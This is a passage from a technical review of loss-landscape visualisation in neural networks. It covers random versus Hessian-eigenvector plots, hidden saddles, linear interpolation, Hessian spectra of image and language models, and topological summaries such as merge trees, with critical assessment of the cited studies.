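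In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks with 10,000 layers or more without skip connections, by choosing random starting weights that preserve the size of the signal. This contradicts Li and colleagues' claim that skip connections are necessary for training extremely deep networks. It also gives some support to their explanation, because starting weights determine where on the landscape training begins but don't change the landscape itself.

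Good starting weights may not be enough on harder tasks. *Deep Isometric Learning for Visual Recognition* (2020) used 34-layer networks on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Removing both batch normalisation and skip connections from a ResNet lowered its performance by more than 10 percentage points. Plain networks, which have neither feature, trained successfully with signal-preserving starting weights, a penalty that kept the weights close to that condition during training, and a modified ReLU, but they needed all three.

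There is also theoretical evidence that skip connections improve the landscape itself. *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (2026) studies two-layer networks with a single input and a penalty on large weights. It proves that a skip connection that adds a straight-line function of the input to the output leaves the best possible solutions unchanged. It also proves that, with the connection, every zero-gradient point where the network classifies all the training examples correctly is one of those best solutions. Gradient descent can therefore no longer get stuck at a worse solution that classifies them all correctly. The benefit can't come from keeping gradients from vanishing or exploding over many layers, because these networks have only two. Whether the result extends to deep networks is unknown.

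*Generalized Convexity and Smoothness via Conjugate Duality* (2026) offers a theory in which skip connections help a randomly initialised deep network quickly reach a state from which it can train well. It presents this as an addition to the vanishing-gradient explanation. The evidence that skip connections help is strong, but several mechanisms could be responsible, and Li and colleagues' plots can't show which are.

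### Predictions from plots

A plot is more informative if researchers use it to predict something they haven't yet measured. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) does this on a small scale. Its training method lowers curvature so that a network can survive errors in the memory that holds its weights. Li and colleagues had found flatter loss surfaces in networks with skip connections, so the paper predicts that the method will help layers with these connections less. Plots of two layers in ResNet-18 looked much the same with and without the method, as predicted. But this was a comparison by eye, and measuring each layer's curvature directly would be a stronger test.

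Reinforcement learning offers a more thorough example. A network called a policy chooses actions, such as moves in a video game, and training adjusts it to earn more reward. The equivalent of the loss landscape is the reward surface, which training tries to climb. *Cliff Diving* (Sullivan, Terry and colleagues, 2022) plotted reward surfaces for 27 standard tasks, including simple control problems, simulated robots and Atari games.

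Most of what Sullivan and colleagues saw in random directions matched what researchers already believed. Easy tasks had large, smooth peaks. Games that give rewards only rarely, such as Montezuma's Revenge, had flat or very noisy surfaces. The plots looked very similar across 18 training runs on each of four tasks, although the team had chosen the scale of each plot by hand to bring out its features.

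Their plots along the gradient, the direction training is meant to follow, looked less familiar. In many tasks the reward stayed level or rose for a short distance and then dropped sharply. They called these drops cliffs and predicted that cliffs would hurt A2C, a standard training method, more than PPO, which limits how much each update can change the policy.

To test this, they picked 12 saved policies facing a cliff and 12 that were not, then trained each a little further. They did this with both A2C and PPO under eight combinations of settings, with ten trials per policy. A2C lost reward at the cliffs under all eight combinations, by an average of 0.3% to 8.5%. At the other policies, it gained reward under seven of the eight. PPO's reward never changed by more than 0.4%.

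The cliffs are therefore real obstacles, and they were visible in the plots before the training test. The result for PPO is harder to interpret because PPO gained almost nothing at the ordinary policies either, so it may have moved too little to fall off a cliff. Sullivan and colleagues also raised some learning rates to make sure training reached the cliffs, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in normal use.

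### Reinforcement-learning controllers

Some recent work uses the plots to diagnose failures. *Visualizing Critic Match Loss Landscapes for Interpretation of Online Reinforcement Learning Control* (Liu, Guo and Gill, 2026) studies controllers made of two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates their future cost. One controller learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. The other failed to steady a simulated spacecraft, although a conventional, non-learning controller could do it within 100 seconds.

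In this kind of training, the critic's targets change as the controller learns, so the landscape isn't fixed. Liu and colleagues froze the data and targets from the last training episode and plotted the critic's loss on a plane fitted to its training path. The cart's surface was a smooth slope, while the spacecraft's had two peaks and two bowls.

| | Cart and pole | Spacecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Stable | Unstable |
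| Sharpness near the final critic | 7.95 | 0.27 |
| Area of low loss | 3.52 | 20.60 |
| Imbalance between directions | 1.45 | 2.65 |
| Control cost, from 0 to 1 | 0.001 | 0.149 |

Sharpness here is the largest rise in loss at a fixed distance from the final critic on the plotted plane. The failed controller had lower sharpness and a larger low-loss area, both of which are usually read as signs of a robust solution. Liu and colleagues define their measures in similar terms. They attribute the large area to several shallow patches joined together, and the low sharpness to the lack of a clear way down. This may be right, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result. Both measures also divide by the spread of the loss over the whole plot, so high peaks elsewhere can make the area around the solution look flatter.

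The comparison uses one representative run from each of two very different tasks, and the outcome was known in advance. It illustrates a failure but gives no evidence that the landscape caused it.

A follow-up paper, *A Loss Landscape Visualization Framework for Interpreting Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and Gill, 2026), compared four versions of the spacecraft controller. Adding three techniques for steadying the critic to one that slows changes in its targets made the critic's surface rounder and lowered its prediction error. The controller still failed, as did the other three versions, so a smoother critic landscape did not guarantee better control.

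The actor's surface had the same wedge shape in every version, steep in one direction and nearly flat in another. Liu and colleagues argue that this shape pushes the controller towards the maximum torque, where it can no longer correct the spacecraft's motion. To change the shape, they suggest penalising strong control actions or rescaling the actor's output. Those changes would test their diagnosis, but they don't try them. They also have no successful spacecraft controller for comparison, so they can't rule out that a working controller would have the same shape.

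### Physics-informed networks

A physics-informed network learns to solve an equation from physics. Its loss measures how far its output is from satisfying the equation, so it needs no labelled examples. Many researchers expect these losses to have difficult landscapes. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard tested this expectation on a one-dimensional equation and on a model of a twisted elastic disc, using small networks with several hundred parameters.

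They compared two losses. One is the sum of the squared errors in the equation at each point. The other, called the Deep Ritz loss, is a physical energy that is lowest at the correct solution. Contrary to their expectations, both gave the bowl-shaped plots described in the previous section.

The smooth plots did not predict how training would go. On the elastic disc, plain gradient descent got stuck in poor local minima with the energy loss but not with the squared error, for both a larger and a smaller network. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard couldn't explain the difference from the landscapes. A random plane through a good solution shows only the loss near that solution, so it can easily miss a poor minimum elsewhere that training gets stuck in.

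In practice, people often estimate these losses from randomly chosen points in space. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard imitated this for the one-dimensional equation by drawing 100 new points for every location on the plot. The squared-error loss kept its bowl shape but became somewhat rougher, while the energy loss looked like pure noise. They could find no earlier report of this difference.

At the exact solution, the error in the equation is zero everywhere, so any sample of points gives the same estimate of the squared error. The energy still varies from place to place, so its estimate depends on which points the program draws. In this problem, the variance was about 100,000 times as large for the energy as for the squared error. This suggests that training with random points should be much noisier with the energy loss, although Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard used fixed points to train the networks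 in these plots.

A solution to a differential equation usually has to take set values at the edges of the region. The original physics-informed method enforces this with extra penalties in the loss, but Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard built the edge values into the network. They acknowledge that leaving out the penalties may be why their landscapes look so simple.

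## What does a two-dimensional plot leave out?

For a network with a million parameters, a plot of the loss on a plane leaves out 999,998 directions. The loss may rise in every direction on the plot and still fall in some of the others, so a point that looks like a minimum may be a saddle point. In *Visualizing High-Dimensional Loss Landscapes with Hessian Directions*, Böttcher and Wheeler (2022) worked out why random planes so often miss saddles, and looked for hidden saddles in trained image classifiers.

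### What a random direction measures

Suppose the gradient is zero at a point $\theta^*$, and you plot the loss along a random direction $\eta$. Each entry of $\eta$ is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The curvature at the centre of the plot is

$$c(\eta) = \sum_i \sum_j H_{ij}\,\eta_i\,\eta_j$$

where $H_{ij}$ is the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of the Hessian. Now average this over many random directions. If $i$ and $j$ differ, $\eta_i$ and $\eta_j$ are independent and each averages zero, so their product also averages zero. If $i$ and $j$ are the same, the product is $\eta_i^2$, which averages 1. Only the diagonal entries remain:

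$$\mathbb{E}[c] = H_{11} + H_{22} + \cdots + H_{NN} = \mathrm{tr}(H) = \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + \cdots + \kappa_N$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and the $\kappa$s are the Hessian's eigenvalues, also called the principal curvatures. The expected curvature of a random line plot is therefore the trace of the full Hessian, in which positive and negative curvatures offset each other. The same holds for a plane, which has two such directions and a cross term that averages to zero.

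In the toy network with two weights, all four entries of the Hessian are 2 at $(1,1)$ on the valley floor. The curvature along $\eta$ is therefore $2(\eta_1+\eta_2)^2$, which averages 4, matching the trace. At the saddle between the valleys, the two principal curvatures are 2 and −2, so the average is zero and the saddle looks flat.

Single plots vary around the average. A random direction of this kind has the same statistics along any set of perpendicular axes, so we can measure it along the principal directions. If its component along the $i$th one is $g_i$, the curvature is

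$$c = \kappa_1 g_1^2 + \kappa_2 g_2^2 + \cdots + \kappa_N g_N^2$$

and its variance is $2(\kappa_1^2 + \cdots + \kappa_N^2)$. When the trace is large compared with the square root of this variance, almost every random line curves upwards.

### A saddle with 800 ways down

Böttcher and Wheeler illustrate this with an artificial loss function. In their notation $n=900$, which gives $2n+1 = 1{,}801$ parameters, and they choose 1,000 uphill directions:

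$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_{1801}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{1000}\theta_i^2 - \sum_{i=1001}^{1800}\theta_i^2\right)$$

The gradient is zero at the point where the last parameter is 1 and all the others are 0. The curvature there is +1 along 1,000 directions, −1 along 800 and 0 along one, so the point is a saddle with nearly as many downward directions as upward ones.

The trace is $1{,}000 - 800 = 200$, and the standard deviation of the curvature along a random line is $\sqrt{2 \times 1{,}800} = 60$. A random line therefore curves downwards only if its curvature is more than three standard deviations below the average. A plane contains many lines, so it is a little more likely to include one that curves downwards. But when Böttcher and Wheeler drew 10,000 random planes, only about 0.5% of them showed a saddle.

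The Hessian printed in Böttcher and Wheeler's 2022 paper has 900 downhill directions, which doesn't match the loss function. Their *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives the correct count of 800.

They also tried a saddle that curves up in 500 directions and down in 500. Its trace is zero, so the plots aren't biased towards showing a minimum, yet about 30% of random planes failed to show a saddle. Taking more planes reveals the saddle if you find each plane's two curvatures first and then average them. Averaging the planes' Hessians first and then finding the curvatures gives a flat surface. This method also needed between 1,000 and 10,000 planes before its averages settled.

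Curvatures of opposite sign can still cancel under filter normalisation. It only turns the expected curvature into a weighted sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, in which filters with larger weights count for more.

The result does give random plots one good use, which is estimating the trace of the Hessian. Böttcher and Wheeler fitted a parabola to 50 points along each of many random lines and averaged the curvatures. This recovered the trace for their test functions without computing any second derivatives. The method works only if the lines are short enough for a parabola to fit.

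### Plots along the Hessian's own directions

To find a saddle, Böttcher and Wheeler plot the loss on a plane along two eigenvectors of the Hessian, the direction that curves up most and the one that curves down most. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard list planes of this kind among the popular methods in their review. The Hessian of a ResNet-56 with 855,770 parameters has about 732 billion entries, but there is a way to find the two directions without writing it out:

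1. Choose a vector $v$. Compute the gradient, multiply each entry by the matching entry of $v$, add up the products, and differentiate the total. The result is $Hv$, the product of the Hessian and the vector.
2. Multiply by $H$ repeatedly. Each multiplication stretches the vector most along the eigenvector whose eigenvalue $\lambda_1$ is largest in size, so that direction comes to dominate. Böttcher and Wheeler use a faster relative of this procedure, the Lanczos method.
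3. Repeat the search with $Hv - \lambda_1 v$ in place of $Hv$. This subtracts $\lambda_1$ from every eigenvalue, so the one at the opposite extreme is now the largest in size.
4. Add $\lambda_1$ back to the result.

For the ResNet-56, the first search finds the largest eigenvalue, 5,007.9. Subtracting this from every eigenvalue shifts their range to between −5,024.3 and 0, so the second search finds −5,024.3. Adding 5,007.9 back gives the smallest eigenvalue, −16.4.

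Böttcher and Wheeler did this for two networks trained on CIFAR-10, and compared the results with filter-normalised random planes.

| | ResNet-56 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 855,770 | 6,956,298 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 5,007.9 | 1,937.5 |
| Smallest eigenvalue | −16.4 | −109.1 |
| Size of the smallest relative to the largest | 0.3% | 5.6% |
| Random plane | Minimum | Minimum |
| Plane along the two eigenvectors | Saddle | Saddle |

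Strictly, the gradient at a saddle point is exactly zero, and stochastic training only gets close to that. But a point where the Hessian has even one negative eigenvalue can't be a minimum, whatever the gradient is.

A step of about 0.2 along the downhill direction in DenseNet-121 reached a training loss less than a tenth of the lowest value on the random plane. The random plot had missed a point that fit the training data better, but the test loss there was large, so the network at that point was not a better classifier. In the 2024 chapter, Böttcher and Wheeler trained two small networks to imitate a wavy curve. Following the downhill direction lowered the training loss by 9% and the test loss by about 1% in the two-layer network. The corresponding reductions in the ten-layer network were 26% and about 6%. They acknowledge that further ordinary training might have achieved as much.

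Eigenvector planes are selective too. If a network has one downhill direction and a million uphill ones, the plane will include the downhill one and show a saddle. It shows the extremes of curvature, whereas a random plane shows something closer to the average. The same contrast matters when researchers compare random and worst-case directions in language models. *Curvature-Aligned Probing for Local Loss-Landscape Stabilization* (2026) uses several of the steepest eigenvectors to study how much one more training example changes the surface near a solution. It proves that, where the surface is close to a parabola, the average squared change along these eigenvectors shrinks at the same rate as in the full space.

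### How much curvature stays hidden?

Li and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in their paper's "note of caution". If a plot along random directions curves downwards anywhere, the full landscape must have downward curvature there too. But a bowl-shaped plot means only that the positive curvatures outweigh the negative ones.

To see what their plots had missed, they computed the full Hessian's smallest and largest eigenvalues, $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$, at each point of several plots and coloured the point by the ratio

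$$\left|\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_{\max}}\right|$$

The ratio was close to zero where the plots looked like bowls and much larger where they looked rugged. For DenseNet, the negative eigenvalues stayed below 1% of the size of the positive ones over a large region.

This map is a good answer to the worry that a bowl-shaped plot might hide downhill curvature as strong as the uphill curvature. In the artificial example with 800 downhill directions, the ratio is 1, so the map would have revealed the saddle. It accounts for every direction at each point, but only for points on the plotted plane.

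The map is less good at ruling out weak downhill curvature. Böttcher and Wheeler's ResNet-56 had a ratio of 0.3%, so it would look like a bowl on the map. The hidden curvature hardly matters for training in that case, because the training loss was already 0.00092 and this type of loss can't go below zero. Their DenseNet-121 had a ratio of 5.6%, well above Li and colleagues' 1%, possibly because the training runs differed. There, the downhill direction did lower the training loss substantially. The ratio also doesn't depend on the number of downhill directions, so it is the same for one eigenvalue of −16 as for 400,000 of them.

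Li and colleagues describe the curvatures of a random plot as weighted averages of the principal curvatures, with weights that follow a chi-square distribution, the distribution of squares of numbers drawn from a bell curve. Böttcher and Wheeler reply that the plot's curvatures are instead weighted averages of the Hessian's entries.

Both descriptions give the same curvature along a single line. At the toy saddle, the Hessian has zeros on its diagonal and −2 off the diagonal. Along the direction $(1,2)$, these entries give a curvature of $2 \times (-2) \times 1 \times 2 = -8$. The squared components of $(1,2)$ along the two principal directions are 0.5 and 4.5. Multiplying them by the principal curvatures, 2 and −2, and adding the results also gives $2 \times 0.5 - 2 \times 4.5 = -8$.

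Böttcher and Wheeler's case is stronger for planes. The directions in which a plotted surface curves most and least depend on the Hessian, so the weights no longer follow a simple chi-square distribution. But each weight is still a square and so can't be negative, which is all that Li and colleagues' first point requires. "Average" is imprecise in either version because the weights don't add up to 1, so the expected curvature is the sum of the principal curvatures, not their mean.

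Large curvatures of opposite sign can cancel and make a region look flat, so Böttcher and Wheeler advise against using flatness in a random plot to judge how well a network will generalise. Solutions with similar plots can also differ in curvature. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) trained a network called EGNN with two optimisers, Adam and Muon. Both solutions had smooth, regular plots, but the Muon solution had a substantially higher largest eigenvalue and trace. Some researchers now report such numbers alongside a plot, as *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) does when comparing transformer designs.

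### The straight line from start to finish

A plot along a line leaves out even more than a plot over a plane. Goodfellow and colleagues nevertheless concluded from such plots that training is easy, because the loss fell steadily along the line from the random start to the trained network. They argued that a coarse search along this line could nearly have trained the network, but noted that they had tested only networks known to perform well.

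Their simplest example is the same two-weight network as the toy, with output $uvx$. Along the line $u=v=t$, the loss is $(t^2-1)^2$, which falls steadily from $t=0$ to $t=1$. This segment starts at a saddle, and the loss curves downwards for more than half its length. The landscape also has a second valley that the segment never meets. The loss can therefore fall steadily along a line even when the landscape is far from a simple bowl.

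The steady fall in loss along the line also isn't specific to one training run. Lucas and colleagues took trained networks whose loss fell steadily along the line from their original starting point, and drew new lines to them from 15 unrelated random starting points. The loss fell steadily along those lines too, although the networks hadn't been trained from any of those points.

Lucas and colleagues offer a partial explanation. As you move along the line, the network's outputs trace a curve that ends at the correct answers. They prove that, with squared-error loss, the loss must fall all the way if this curve turns through less than a right angle in total. A curve that moved away from the target and still reached it would have to turn by at least that much. The condition isn't necessary, since the loss also fell all the way for many networks whose curves turned more.

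They also counted how often the loss rose somewhere along the line. These are their results for classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing that used batch normalisation:

| Learning rate | Lines with a bump, SGD | Lines with a bump, Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% of 20 | 17% of 24 |
| 0.01 | 0% of 24 | 83% of 24 |
| 0.1 | 0% of 24 | 100% of 16 |
| 1.0 | 83% of 24 | 100% of 4 |

Every network in the table reached a training loss below 0.1. For a given design and dataset, SGD and Adam work on the same landscape. Their lines differ because they end at different solutions, so a bump can't show that the landscape as a whole is difficult.

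*Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* uses two artificial functions to prove that the shape of the loss along a straight line from the start of training to the end can be completely unrelated to the difficulty of the problem. The first function is NP-hard to minimise, meaning no known method can solve every case efficiently. It also has an extra variable that is easy to minimise. If training starts with this variable far from zero, its contribution dominates the loss along the line, which then falls in a smooth, convex curve. The second function is a circular valley around a central hill, tilted so that one side is lowest. Gradient descent can follow the valley round, but a straight line from the high side to the low side goes over the hill.

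The same paper explains why the line often has a long flat stretch in deep networks. If the starting weights are very small, each layer's weights are about $\alpha$ times their final size at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line. A signal that passes through $r$ layers is therefore multiplied by about $\alpha^r$, while the last layer's constants are multiplied only by $\alpha$. Halfway along the line in a ten-layer network, the signal is at about 0.1% of its final strength and the constants are at 50%. The constants then determine the output, so the network gives every image the same label. When the researchers made the constants shrink as fast as the signal, the flat stretch in the error rate became much shorter, but the flat stretch in the loss remained because the signal was still weak.

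The barriers on lines that start slightly later in training also appear in a larger network. In *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, Frankle found them in a ResNet-50 on lines that began at about step 256 of 112,590, and they disappeared only on lines that began after step 50,000. Frankle plotted the loss on test images because using the full ImageNet training set would have taken too much compute, so these lines strictly cross a different surface from the one that training descends.

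Vlaar and Frankle also plotted test loss. These are some of the changes they made to training, with the results:

| Change | Line | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed learning rate of 0.01, compared with other fixed rates | Flat stretch | Higher |
| More weight decay | Flat stretch | Lower |
| Deeper network | Higher bumps in individual blocks | Higher |
| Pre-training on random labels, without weight decay | Higher bumps | Lower |
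| Starting from the top of a bump | No bump | Higher |
| No batch normalisation | No bump | Lower |

Each shape occurs with both higher and lower accuracy. The experiments with pre-training on real and on random labels would not have shown this on their own, because in those two experiments smoother lines went with higher accuracy.

Vlaar and Frankle got more detail by moving one block of layers at a time from its starting weights to its final weights, with the rest of the network already trained. For some blocks of ResNet-18, the loss had clear bumps along this path, even though it was mostly flat when the whole network was moved at once. Training those blocks with a lower learning rate removed the bumps but made the finished network substantially less accurate.

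## Can the shape of a landscape be measured instead of drawn?

Researchers also describe landscapes with numbers, so they can compare networks without judging plots by eye. Some numbers measure how the loss curves around a single point. Others, from topology, describe a surface's separate low regions and the heights at which they join.

### Estimating the Hessian's spectrum

The Hessian's spectrum is the full list of its eigenvalues, one for each parameter. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, estimate how these are distributed with a method called stochastic Lanczos quadrature:

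1. Draw a random vector $v$ with one entry per parameter.
2. Multiply it by the Hessian $m$ times, using the gradient trick from the previous section. After each multiplication, remove the new vector's overlap with the earlier ones. This condenses the Hessian into an $m \times m$ matrix.
3. Find that small matrix's eigenvalues. Each one stands for a group of the Hessian's eigenvalues, and its weight estimates how much of $v$ lies along that group's directions.
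4. Repeat with other random vectors and average the results.

The weights work as a count because a random vector's squared length is, on average, split equally among the principal directions. In the toy network at $(1,1)$, the eigenvalues are 4 along $(1,1)$ and 0 along $(1,-1)$. The vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ has 98% of its squared length along the first direction and 2% along the second, so it gives a bad count on its own. Over many random vectors, the shares average 50% each. In a large network, each group contains many directions, so one vector can be enough.

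Ghorbani and colleagues used 90 multiplications to estimate the distribution of eigenvalues. On a network with 15,910 parameters, small enough to compute every eigenvalue exactly, the estimate was nearly identical to the true distribution. For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the calculation for each random vector took about half as long as training the network.

### The bulk and the outliers

Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016) found in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* that the bulk of near-zero eigenvalues depends on the network's design, while the few large outliers depend on the data. Small classifiers had roughly one outlier per class. Ghorbani and colleagues found that more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero in much larger image classifiers.

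The Hessian should have many zero eigenvalues when a network has more parameters than its data can determine, as the toy model does. If a network fits its data perfectly under squared error, its Hessian has at most one nonzero eigenvalue for each number in the training answers.

*Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020) attributes the outliers to averages of the network's features and error signals. The features have a large average that all images share, and the error signals sent back during training have a different average for each class. Combining the shared average with each class's average error gives one steep direction per class. *Dissecting Hessian* (2020) likewise attributes the outliers to layer inputs that are dominated by their mean. Batch normalisation subtracts that mean, which explains why the outliers are much smaller in networks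 that use it.

Outlier eigenvalues can slow training because the largest one limits the learning rate. Suppose the curvature is 1,000 in one direction and 1 in another. The learning rate then has to stay below 0.002, and at 0.001 each step covers only 0.1% of the remaining distance in the flatter direction.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested this by changing how batch normalisation computes its averages. They predicted that using averages from the whole dataset, instead of from each batch, would bring the outliers back. It did, and a ResNet-32 trained much more slowly, although its largest eigenvalue stayed about the same. This is fairly good evidence that the outliers slow training, because they made a prediction and tested it with an intervention, though the change may have affected training in other ways. The result also shows that measuring only the largest eigenvalue can miss the problem.

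Another of their results seems to contradict Li and colleagues' plots. Removing the skip connections from a ResNet-32 moved all the eigenvalues towards zero, so by this measure the landscape became smoother. But the eigenvalues describe curvature at a single point, while the plots cover a much larger region. Raw eigenvalues also depend on the size of the weights, which the plots correct for.

The spectrum covers every direction, including those a slice leaves out. But you can't tell from a zero eigenvalue how soon the loss rises further out, which matters for the local learning coefficient, covered later.

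### Spectra of language models

A language model chooses the next token (a word or piece of a word), so its classes are the entries in its vocabulary. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) measured the spectrum of a 150-million-parameter transformer with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. In runs with batches of 1 and 64, the number of large eigenvalues roughly matched the size of the vocabulary. The directions of these eigenvalues lay mostly in the final layer, which scores the possible next tokens. With batches of 1,024 this group of large eigenvalues disappeared, probably because the Adam optimiser's rescaling of each parameter cancelled it.

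The smaller eigenvalues followed a power law, with the $i$th largest proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. The exponent $\alpha$ was about 0.65 for the Hessian and about 0.96 for the Gauss-Newton matrix, a version of the Hessian that treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights. With an exponent of 1, the ten-millionth eigenvalue would be a hundredth of the hundred-thousandth. Both would look like zero on an ordinary plot, so a bulk "near zero" can still have a lot of structure.

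Seeing this structure took 1,200 multiplications, and storing the vectors for one saved network took about 750 gigabytes. As a rule of thumb, $m$ multiplications can resolve eigenvalues as small as about $1/m^2$ times the largest, or roughly one part in 1.4 million here.

Estimates for the largest models are much coarser. *HessFormer* (2025) could not go beyond ten multiplications on a 70-billion-parameter model, because rounding errors produced "ghost" eigenvalues, false copies of real ones. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) also used ten, on a 120-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. By the same rule of thumb, ten multiplications can't resolve anything smaller than about 1% of the largest eigenvalue.

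Granziol and Juarev found very large negative eigenvalues in the OpenAI model. They infer that it had not memorised the test text and suggest a possible link to hallucination, though they call the plot only indicative. The eigenvalues show that a change in the weights could lower the loss on that text, but they are weak evidence about why the model hallucinates, since the experiment didn't measure hallucination.

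The results can also depend on a numerical setting. To save memory, Granziol and Juarev estimate each product from the gradients at two nearby points:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(\theta+\varepsilon v)-\nabla L(\theta-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is too small, rounding errors obscure the difference. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the result averages the curvature over a wide region. In a 160-million-parameter model, clear outliers appeared for $\varepsilon$ between 0.0001 and 0.001, but not at 0.00001 or 0.01.

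Meterez and colleagues tested how far from a point its curvature remains a good guide to the loss. At various stages of training, they replaced the real loss with a quadratic approximation and trained on that instead. They counted the approximation as accurate while it predicted the fall in the real loss to within 10%. With batches of 64, an approximation made halfway through training failed almost at once, but one made 90% of the way through stayed accurate for another 8.4% of the run. Curvature measured late in training is therefore a better guide to the steps that follow. The approximation uses the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues, so these results don't cover the negative curvature in the full Hessian.

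### Merge trees and persistence

Topology offers a way to summarise a wider region. Suppose these are the losses on a grid of 15 points:

$$\begin{matrix} 8 & 6 & 8 & 9 & 7\\ 1 & 9 & 3 & 4 & 2\\ 9 & 8 & 7 & 8 & 9 \end{matrix}$$

If water rises evenly across the whole grid, a pool appears on the left at level 1, a second on the right at level 2, and a third in the middle at level 3. Two wet points are connected if they touch at a side or a corner. The middle and right pools join at level 4. At level 6 they join the left pool through the gap in the top row, bypassing the 9 between them. No new pools form after that.

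A merge tree records this history with a leaf for each minimum (here at levels 1, 2 and 3) and a branching point for each saddle where pools join (here at levels 4 and 6). When two pools meet, the one with the higher minimum counts as ending. Its persistence is the level where it ends minus the level where it began. The middle pool has a persistence of $4-3=1$ and the right pool $6-2=4$, while the left pool never ends. A persistence barcode draws each pool as a bar from its first level to its last, so deeper basins have longer bars.

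The result depends on which points count as neighbours. If diagonal points didn't count, the 6 in the top row would become a fourth minimum, and the left and middle pools would join at 8 instead of 6.

*Barcodes as Summary of Loss Function Topology* (2019) computed barcodes for small networks and noted that the joining points correspond to transition states in chemistry. Geniesse, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Visualizing Loss Functions as Topological Landscape Profiles*, turn the tree into a flat drawing of its basins. This works for a grid with any number of dimensions, since building the tree requires only the loss at each point and a list of which points are neighbours.

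A tree built on a slice has the same limitations as the slice, including its false minima. The height of a barrier on the slice is also only an upper limit on its true height, because adding directions keeps every existing path and may open a lower one. *Landscaper* gives an example from networks that predict the outcomes of chemical reactions, where basins that looked separate along three directions were part of one connected valley when it used five.

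### Do these summaries track performance?

Xie, Geniesse and colleagues (*Evaluating Loss Landscapes from a Topology Perspective*, 2024) computed merge trees for two-dimensional slices of the loss landscape, taken along random directions or the steepest Hessian directions. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 four times with skip connections and four times without. The networks without skip connections had more saddles in their trees and slightly lower accuracy, 90% against 92% on average. The plot for one of these networks looked simple until the researchers cut off its highest values, which revealed finer structure. The merge tree already included that structure because it doesn't depend on the plot's vertical scale.

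They also trained physics-informed networks on an equation for a moving wave. As they raised the wave's speed from 1 to 10, both the error and the number of saddles rose, so in both experiments more saddles went with worse performance. Average persistence was less consistently related to performance. It rose with the error in the physics-informed networks but was lower in the less accurate ResNets.

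Averaging may be the cause. The two finished pools in the example grid have an average persistence of 2.5. Adding three shallow dips with a persistence of 0.5 each would make the surface rougher but lower the average to 1.3.

*Landscaper* combines depth and size in a score called the saddle-minimum average distance, or SMAD:

$$\mathrm{SMAD}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{R}\cdot\frac{w_i}{N}$$

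Here $n$ is the number of minima, $p_i$ is the climb from minimum $i$ to the first saddle above it, and $R$ is the range of losses on the grid. The basin of minimum $i$ contains $w_i$ of the $N$ grid points. In the example, the climbs are 5, 1 and 2, and the range is 8. If each point drains towards its lowest neighbour, the basins contain 6, 3 and 6 points, which gives a SMAD of 0.125.

A lower score doesn't necessarily mean a smoother landscape, although *Landscaper* interprets it that way. The basins' shares of the grid add up to at most 1, and the formula then divides by the number of minima, so adding basins can lower the score. Two equal basins, each half as deep as the full range, score 0.25, while four such basins score 0.125.

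The tests so far are small:

- **ResNet-20.** The 40-fold fall in roughness with skip connections, mentioned earlier, is less secure than it sounds. Without skip connections, the score's standard deviation across runs (0.0098) was larger than its mean (0.0057).
- **Three image classifiers.** The well-trained network scored 0.130, the undertrained one 0.234 and the overfitted one 0.294. Their test accuracies were 88%, 49% and 55%. The networks differed in training data, training length and several other settings, so many things could explain the scores.
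- **A language model called MultiBERT.** Between steps 20,000 and 40,000 of one training run, SMAD fell from 0.107 to 0.065 while the Hessian's trace rose tenfold. This shows that the two measures can disagree, but not which one says more about performance.
- **Six versions of a chemistry network.** SMAD had a rank correlation of 0.93 with error on data from a different source. The networks' error on the original kind of test data ranks them almost as well, with a correlation of 0.90. Adding SMAD to that error did improve predictions of the new error's size, but six networks are too few to settle much.

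Curvature did better than SMAD in another comparison, of two networks that predict ten properties of molecules. The difference in the networks' Hessian traces had a rank correlation of −0.77 with the gap in their errors, while SMAD had no significant correlation with it. *Landscaper* concludes that lower curvature goes with better accuracy, but its table suggests the opposite, since SchNet, one of the two networks, did relatively better on properties where its trace was relatively larger. The ten errors are also in different units, so ranking the gaps may not mean much.

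### Combining local and global measures

Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, trained thousands of networks, varying their size, data and training settings. For local shape they used the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and trace, computed with an open-source library called PyHessian. For global shape they used mode connectivity. They trained a flexible curve between two finished networks to keep the loss along it low, then found the point $\theta_c$ on the curve where the loss differed most from the average of the two ends:

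$$\mathrm{mc} = \frac{L(\theta_1)+L(\theta_2)}{2} - L(\theta_c)$$

If both networks have a training error of 1% and the curve peaks at 5%, the score is −4, which indicates a barrier. A score near zero means the two networks are well connected. The measurements sorted the networks into four regimes:

| Regime | Training loss | Curvature | Curve between two trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | High | Crosses a barrier |
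| II | High | High | Reaches a lower loss than either network |
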